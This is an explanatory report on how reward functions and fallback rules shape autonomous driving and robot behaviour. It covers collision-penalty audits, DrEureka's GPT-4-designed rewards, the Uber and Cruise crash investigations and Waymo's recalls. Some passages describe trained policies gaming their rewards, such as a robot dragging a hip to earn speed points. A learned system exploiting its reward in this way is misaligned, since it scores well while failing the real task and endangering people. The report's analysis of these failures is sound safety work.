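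The most cautious of the nine rewards breaks even at about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies that those drivers crash about once every 2,000 km. By the same estimate, the intersection reward makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes about 18,000 times as often as they do. For that reward to break even at the drunk teenagers' crash rate, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

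This comparison is somewhat unfair to the intersection reward, because turning at an intersection is riskier than driving an average 20 metres of road, and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. But even if the teenagers met one intersection per kilometre and had all their crashes there, the penalty would still need to be about 3,600. Training also used a discount factor of 0.99, which the audit leaves out. Applying it at every step changes the break-even point from one crash in six turns to about one in eight.

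### Why the fault stays hidden in a simulator

All of these rewards give more points for finishing a trip than for crashing, so an agent that can finish will learn to do so. Seeing the car avoid collisions won't show its designers how the reward weighs a small risk of crashing against saving time.

The intersection reward gives a crash 10.9 points less than a success and deducts 0.01 points for each time step. A policy that saves one step on every turn therefore scores higher on average even if it causes one extra crash in 1,100 turns. In a test of 100 turns, the faster policy would probably have no extra crash and would look better.

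Trip length can hide a weak penalty too. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published a reward in 2019 that gives a car up to 5 points per tenth of a second for driving at a suitable speed, minus a constant 0.1. A collision subtracts 10 points and leaving the lane subtracts 1 more, a total the car can earn back in less than a quarter of a second. But in their simulator a collision also ended the trip, so the car lost everything it could still have earned. On a 25-second trip, that is 1,225 points at the start and 49 with one second to go. The loss from a crash therefore depends mostly on how much of the trip is left. If the same reward were used where a car could drive on after a light bump, the loss would fall to 11 points, and the car could score higher by shoving an obstacle aside to save a quarter of a second.

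Heavier traffic changes the sums because it makes waiting longer. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocked the car's view of the intersection. Staying put then costs 3 points, and if the other figures stay the same, driving pays at anything below about one crash in three turns. The reward is thus most lenient about crashes when the car can see least. With no time limit and no discounting, a car that expected to wait more than about 200 seconds for a gap would score higher by driving into the traffic. (At a discount factor of 0.99, even waiting forever costs only 1 point, so an agent trained that way would stay where it was.)

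One reason to keep collision penalties low is that an agent that crashes constantly at the start of training may learn from a heavy penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty light enough for an untrained agent becomes too light as the agent improves. They propose setting the true reward to reflect a level of risk people would accept, then starting training with a smaller collision penalty and raising it to its true value. To set that value, they suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life.

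### Checking rewards automatically

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, which they consider hard to apply. Looking for loopholes by hand is impractical in a task as complex as driving, because someone has to imagine the situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded. They propose starting from programs that generate critical traffic scenarios, which researchers already use to test driving policies.

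Such a search might start with the weaknesses described in their review. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context. Several set a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, regardless of traffic density or weather. The simplest safety terms gave the same penalty to a slow bump and a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. Nine publications left out passenger comfort.

Researchers have since partly automated the preference check for robot arms. For *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), people steered a real robot through successful and failed attempts at three tasks, such as picking up a cube. The researchers then scored the recordings with rewards that their system had generated. The rewards ranked successes above failures about 96.5% of the time. The test is quick, uses real motion and needs no trained policy. But all the failures came from people trying to do the task, so the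 test provides little evidence about how the rewards would score the odd behaviour that an optimiser might find.

### From simulated physics to real physics

Training a robot on hardware is slow and can break it, so researchers usually train in a simulator and copy the policy across. The robot then faces an environment shift the moment someone switches it on. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap as

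$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where ψ is a single performance measure applied in both places. Real sensors are noisy and miss things, motors respond late, and objects slide and bounce differently from their simulated versions. The reward contributes as well. Designers tend to write it by watching the simulator they have instead of measuring the real world, so it leaves out cases that the simulator never produces.

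The usual remedy for differences in physics between the simulator and the real robot is domain randomisation, in which the simulator keeps drawing new values for properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training. The policy is normally trained for good average performance over the range of values, rather than for the best worst case as in a robust MDP. If the range is too narrow, it may not include the real robot's values, and if it is too wide, the policy may learn nothing useful.

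Varying the physics does not change the reward formula. If the formula has no term for motor strain, a policy may learn to slam its joints around, because the simulated motors don't burn out. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out that this also biases automated reward design. Policies that over-exert the motors or move unnaturally often score higher in simulation, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring reward will tend to discard rewards with safety terms.

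### A language model that writes the reward and the physics

DrEureka uses a language model, GPT-4, to write both the reward and the randomisation ranges. It first gives the model a task description, a safety instruction and the simulator's code, and the model writes several rewards as programs. DrEureka then trains a policy on each reward, sends the scores and training statistics to the model, and prompts it for better rewards. It keeps the reward whose policy scores highest.

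The next step measures how much the physics can change before that policy fails. The system varies one physical parameter at a time and records the range in which the policy still works. GPT-4 then receives these ranges, picks which parameters to randomise and usually narrows their ranges. For example, the policy still worked when gravity changed by up to 1 m/s² either way, and in one configuration GPT-4 chose 0.2 m/s², enough to imitate slight slopes. GPT-4 writes 16 such configurations, and the system trains policies on each.

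In the main test, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. Ma and colleagues compared their system with a reward and randomisation ranges that other researchers had designed by hand for the same robot.

| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
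| GPT-4, safety instruction | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of the safety instruction. In simulation, the policy trained without it was faster, at 1.83 m/s against 1.70. It had learned to move with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground, and on the real track the robot fell on its face at the starting line. Its reward added up terms for speed, smooth commands and little rotation, so a dragging robot could still earn the reward for speed. The safer reward multiplies its terms, so a robot whose body sinks 10 centimetres below its target height loses about 39% of its reward at any speed.

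The first and fourth rows both use the human randomisation ranges, so the difference between them shows the effect of replacing the human reward with GPT-4's. The robot's speed was almost the same with both rewards, although it went further with GPT-4's and its speed varied less. Most of the gain in speed came from the new ranges. Ma and colleagues also compared the two rewards in simulation, using the same ranges for both, and GPT-4's reward led to faster learning and better final performance, but this advantage hardly shows in the physical robot's speed.

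When GPT-4 had to choose the ranges without knowing what the first policy could tolerate, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved in jerky and dangerous ways, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor protection. Nobody has a reliable way to spot such policies in advance, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. They found their best policy by running all 16 on the robot, so the average result is a fairer guide than the best one to what a new user would get.

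People also supplied much of the safety knowledge. The instruction for the walking task gave the right height for the body and asked for level posture, smooth leg movements and joints kept within their limits. GPT-4 turned these requirements into a formula with workable weights, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have thought of them itself. None of the reported tests on the robot combined the unsafe reward with randomised physics, so it's unclear whether randomisation alone would have prevented the dragging gait.

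On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as it could. The human-designed policy turned it 3.24 radians and never dropped it. On average, the 16 new policies turned it 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds. The best of them turned it 9.39 radians without dropping it.

Ma and colleagues then had the robot walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no hand-designed reward existed. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, though a real one squashes and bounces. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average, while a person held a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe area. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes, even when people kicked the ball or let the air out. The kicks were the closest these trials came to an adversary, but nobody trained an opponent to find the kick that would bring the robot down,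 as researchers trained one to beat KataGo.

### Video as a critic

Later systems are still tested mostly in simulation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared earlier methods on four sets of simulated tasks, with the same feedback and training budgets for each method, and found that a combination of a few simple design choices outperformed every method it evaluated.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe how a four-legged robot told to trot might drag its hind legs while pulling itself along with its front legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. This dragging is visible on video but may not show up in training statistics. In their system, one model writes rewards and another watches videos of the trained policies and describes what looks wrong. The system records every attempt, so it can return to an earlier reward when a change makes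 things worse.

In simulation, a panel of three other video models gave the new system's behaviour 4.14 out of 5 for how well it matched the request, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People comparing videos of three of the gaits preferred the new system's version 51% to 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage. The panel also wrongly gave one rival method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although that policy scored 0% on a measure that combines survival, speed, smoothness and the timing of the feet.

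Sadikoglu and colleagues tested their trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2. The policy kept a steadier rhythm than both the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. It also set the robot's feet down more smoothly than the manufacturer's controller, though that controller timed the diagonal pairs of legs more exactly. Each controller had only seven or eight trials, which is enough to show that a gait can work with real friction and motors but too few to establish how often it fails. A policy that falls in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of getting through eight runs without a fall.

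More trials would need more robot time and more judging, and automatic judges are not yet good at telling success from failure. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 (guessing would score 0.5) on one benchmark of robot manipulation.

Such judges can also serve as the reward itself, which lets a robot train directly on hardware and avoids the gap between simulated and real physics. *RoboReward* (2026) used a vision-language model to score a real robot arm as it learned to open a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a towel. Training with these scores gave results much closer to those from human-given rewards than training with a general robotics model's scores did. But *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that such models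 can score an identical movement differently when someone rephrases the instruction.

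## Accident investigations: the Uber and Cruise crashes

A few trials on a real robot will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in millions of miles. Crash investigators begin with a rare failure that has already happened and a recording of it. Two investigations of self-driving cars give enough detail to trace what the designers had programmed the software to do. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Neither company published a reward function, but the investigators found thresholds and fallback rules that served part of the same purpose.

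### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It is based largely on the car's data.

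The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its idea of what she was kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two |
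| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For vehicles and bicycles, that goal was usually to follow their lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore stopped using her earlier movement across the road to predict her path.

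The designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The system did not assign such pedestrians a goal of crossing, though it could still predict a crossing from their speed if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect such crossings, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber even trained its operators for this.

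### The one-second pause

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. For these cases, Uber had added a rule known as action suppression, which withheld braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over.

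Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. However, the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these crashes.

After the pause, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The operator got no warning when the pause began, so the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

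The pause by itself probably explains little of that speed. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her and doing 43 mph. If it had started braking then, as hard as its own limits allowed and with no delay in the brakes, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber adopted a limit of 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking could build up. With that limit and the same cap on braking force, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

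Predicting the pedestrian's path correctly would have helped far more. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash.

### What the pause assumed about the operator

Holding back the brakes for a second makes sense if somebody else is about to use them. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real and m the chance that the operator takes over in time. Let c be the cost of braking hard for nothing, and h the harm that a second's delay does in a real emergency if the operator fails to react. Braking at once is better when

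$$q\,(1-m)\,h > (1-q)\,c.$$

Suppose h is 1,000 times c. If the operator takes over in 99 out of 100 emergencies, braking at once is better only when more than about 9% of alarms are real. If the operator never takes over, that threshold drops to about 0.1%. If one in 20 alarms is real, pausing is therefore right with the attentive operator but badly wrong with the inattentive one, even though h and c are the same. The penalty for touching the table failed in a similar way when the floor became more slippery.

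The operator in Tempe had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The agency blamed these three failings on Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk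 while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list the system's braking rules as a factor, but concluded separately that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier.

The rules still depended on the operator's attention, and Uber had done little to keep operators attentive. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the video. Research that the NTSB cites also suggests that people notice a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. If so, m falls as the driving software improves, and a pause that was safe when the car often needed help may become dangerous later.

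### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. Its driver had not braked, and fled afterwards. The impact threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph.

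Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian either.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) finds more fault with the car's driving. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was walking through its lane, because it predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's forecasts had her and the Nissan on paths that could collide, but its planning software considered only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

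The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

### When pulling over is wrong

Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard that defines the term does not require the risk to be as low as possible.

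After a collision, it is usually best for a car to pull out of traffic before stopping, but that is a terrible response when somebody is under the car. A considerate human driver also pulls over if another car scrapes the door. A car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block a fire engine, and Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for obstructing streets and emergency crews.

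Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's response to a collision depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. If the car had correctly registered a frontal collision with the pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop and remained stationary.

However, the rule relied on two incorrect inputs. Just before impact, the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which the rule required stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so it moved. If either input had been correct, the car would apparently have stayed where it was. Exponent found that the failure to keep recognising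 her as a pedestrian had not affected the response, because the rule also treated unidentified objects as possible pedestrians.

The car eventually stopped because of a rule meant for mechanical trouble. The woman's body was holding it back, which made its wheels turn by different amounts, and the software registered this as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

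Koopman criticises the reliance on a minimal risk condition in complicated situations. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. He would also have the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman.

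Cruise had five grades of response to malfunctions, from continuing for the rest of the shift to stopping quickly in the lane. But the grade depended on how well the car could still drive, and after the collision it could still drive perfectly well.

A short wait does little harm by comparison. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for ten seconds, moving immediately is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000. The chance can't be nearly that low when the car has just hit something it treats as a possible pedestrian.

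Cruise recalled the software on all 950 cars and updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. It said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise did not specify in its filing whether the new software is better at locating impacts or more cautious when the location is uncertain. Greater caution would also protect people when the sensors fail in some other way.

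### Which kind of failure each crash was

Checking what the rules would do given the true facts helps to separate a faulty specification from faulty perception. In Tempe, by 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had detected that something was in its lane and a collision was imminent. It still classified the woman as a bicycle, but that part of the failure was in the specification, because the braking rule required the system to wait a second and then slow down gently whichever she was.

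The earlier part of the Tempe crash is a more mixed case. The changing labels were perception errors, but ignoring an object's past positions after every label change was a design decision. That decision turned a fairly harmless confusion about labels into a serious error about movement.

In San Francisco, the immediate failure was in perception, because the car would have responded correctly if it had identified the situation accurately. The rule also contributed, because it treated an uncertain reading as certain. Better sensors might have prevented the dragging, as might a rule that made the car wait longer before moving, even with the same sensors.

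Neither crash looks like goal misgeneralisation. The Cruise robotaxi pulled over fairly competently when it should have stayed still, but it was following an instruction that engineers had written, not a different goal acquired in training. There is also no sign of reward hacking, in which an optimiser would have found and exploited a loophole in these rules.

### Reading the rules as a reward

A rule that chooses between two actions implicitly ranks them, and in that respect it works like a reward. Uber's rule ranked avoiding a false alarm above braking a second earlier. Cruise's rule ranked moving out of the lane above staying still after a side impact, but ranked staying still higher after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

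The rules don't show how much the designers cared about each outcome. Uber's pause is equally consistent with thinking a real collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking and trusting the operator, or with caring less about collisions and trusting the operator less. Only the product (1 − m)h matters in the inequality above, so beliefs about operators and values can't be inferred separately from the rule. Knox and colleagues checked published driving rewards by working out the crash rate at which driving scores higher than parking, but nobody can check these rules that way because they don't assign points to outcomes.

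A set of rules also lacks a common scale for settling conflicts between them. Cruise's software chose a manoeuvre based on the type of collision and continued it until another rule interrupted it. A reward function with a large enough penalty for injuring someone would have counted against moving the robotaxi for any reason, if the software suspected that the pedestrian was there.

Cruise may have had such a function somewhere in its planning software, but the company blacked out much of the technical analysis, including most of the section on how the car chose its response. Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise even concealed how many cameras the car used. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The timings come from recorded data and are probably reliable, but the designers' reasons for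 choosing these rules are harder to judge.

### How often, and compared with what

A crash report can explain a failure down to fractions of a second and still give almost no idea of how common it is. Cruise estimated that without the software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Krisher, *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*, 2023). Its cars had driven a little over five million miles at the time of the crash. One crash in that distance is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

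Even Cruise's estimate is less reassuring for a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

Other records are little help with this fault. *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, and three of those caused injuries. These figures give some indication of how often the cars hit people, but with so few collisions, a fault in what the cars do afterward had few chances to appear. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the investigation closed, so the updated rule has no substantial driverless record either. A larger fleet with many reported incidents, such as Waymo's, provides more data.

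It is also hard to establish what a different design would have done. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a favourable result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

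Uber's simulation of its revised software is weaker evidence, because its engineers had made the changes after studying this crash. Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, whereas the cars that had used the pause in Tempe drove at up to 45 mph.

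## A robotaxi fleet's record of failures and repairs, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It owns the cars and updates their software as a fleet, so its record includes several cases that show what happened when the cars followed a rule in new conditions, and what happened when they went back on the road after engineers changed it. Nobody controlled the conditions, though, and Waymo wrote much of the record itself.

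Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five safety recalls with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, and the cars mostly stay in service.

| Problem | Recall | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | new software by 17 November 2025 |
| Driving into flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | limits on where and when cars drive, pending a final fix |
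| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | new software by 29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | still in development in late November |
| Responding wrongly to police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | new software by 6 November 2026 |

The first three vehicle counts come from Waymo's filings. For November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) both give 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing.

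### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could also send remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff couldn't answer them quickly enough. Some cars held up traffic on streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

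Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. A simple queue, with invented numbers, illustrates how the same check can then cause a blockage. Suppose each car drives for 40 minutes on average before it needs an answer, and the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. An outage that affects 40 cars produces one request a minute, and each gets an answer almost at once. At 400 cars the staff are fully occupied. At 800 cars, requests arrive at 20 a minute and the queue grows by 10 a minute. It stops growing only when so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send just 10 requests a minute. With N cars, T minutes of driving between requests and C answers a minute, the number of cars waiting settles at about

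$$N - CT$$

whenever N is larger than CT. In this example, that is 400 cars, half the total, and each waits about 40 minutes. If the resulting jams make cars ask twice as often, T falls to 20 and the number waiting rises to 600.

The rule looks reasonable for any one car, because asking takes only a few seconds when staff are free. But the wait depends on how many other cars are asking, so tests on single cars or in small outages would not reveal the problem. The environment shift here was a change in the population of other agents, which were Waymo's own cars.

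In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car independently. Smith also considers whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or had rejected everything the staff suggested. Waymo's account fits an overload better than either of these, but Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the waits.

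The rule allowed a car to hold up traffic while it waited for a slow answer from staff, who were too few to meet demand. Perception was probably not the main problem, since the cars could generally recognise dark signals. Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively. In the illustration, halving the requests would let the same staff support 800 cars instead of 400, but if the fleet also doubled, staff would be as busy as before. Fewer checks also give staff fewer chances to catch mistakes.

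### Getting out of a school bus's way

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

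The school district in Austin, Texas, had soon documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, The Robot Report writes, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent software fixes were enough.

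Waymo explained the fault in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a different method of predicting what other road users would do. After that release, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to get it out of the way.

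The software therefore contained both a faulty prediction and a faulty ranking, which put clearing the way above staying stopped. The ranking did no harm as long as the two never conflicted, just as a delivery robot's reward weight on wet concrete makes no difference if the robot never meets any. The new prediction method brought them into conflict. Waymo's repair changed the ranking, so the car should stay stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out even if it wrongly predicts that it is in the way. This is probably more robust than correcting the prediction alone.

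Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and sent the new software to the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the company's safety board looked at the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

### Passings after the repair

A Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after every affected car had received the new software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed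 the bus while it was stopped.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. Still, the agent's answer was clearly wrong. The November repair wouldn't have prevented this passing, since the car moved because of the answer and not to get out of the bus's way. The specification may also be at fault. Asking staff took time in the blackout, and here it introduced an error after the car had already stopped correctly. A rule could require a second opinion before a car drives past something that might be a loading school bus, but that would mean more requests.

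The NTSB is also investigating an event in Austin on 25 March in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the December recall had fixed the problem. The agency had identified "a large number" of reports of vehicles passing school buses, most of them after Waymo finished installing the repair. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

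A majority of passings after the repair is weaker evidence that the repair failed than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA opened the query nearly a year later, after roughly 35 weeks of school, excluding holidays. If passings had continued at the same weekly rate, about four-fifths of them would have come after the repair, even without fleet growth. A bare majority would therefore mean that the rate had fallen a lot. NHTSA gave no totals when it opened the query, so outsiders can't tell whether the share was a bare majority or closer to four-fifths.

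Even a much lower rate would leave the remaining passings unexplained. Some may be staff errors like the one in January, and others may come from faults the recall never addressed. NHTSA says it will look for the causes as well as assess the repair. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus without being cited.

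Austin's school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–2026 school year, and officials told a local station that human drivers committed the vast majority. But human drivers also make up the vast majority of Austin's traffic, so a fair comparison would need the number of times human drivers and robotaxis each encountered a stopped school bus.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

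The clearest specification fault in the series was in how the software responded to flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. As Waymo describes it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but on faster roads the software could respond to a flood the same way.

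Waymo's interim repair did not change that response. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. This limits the conditions in which the cars operate instead of correcting the specification, and it protects them only from floods that somebody foresees.

Freeway construction zones caused trouble for longer. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction.

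In the filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to cars that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This leaves open whether the cause was a specification fault (wrong priorities), a perception fault (missed recognition), or both. Waymo changed the software to address both faults. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they might be in a construction zone, which should reduce the danger whichever fault put them there.

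Freeway rides resumed from 25 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

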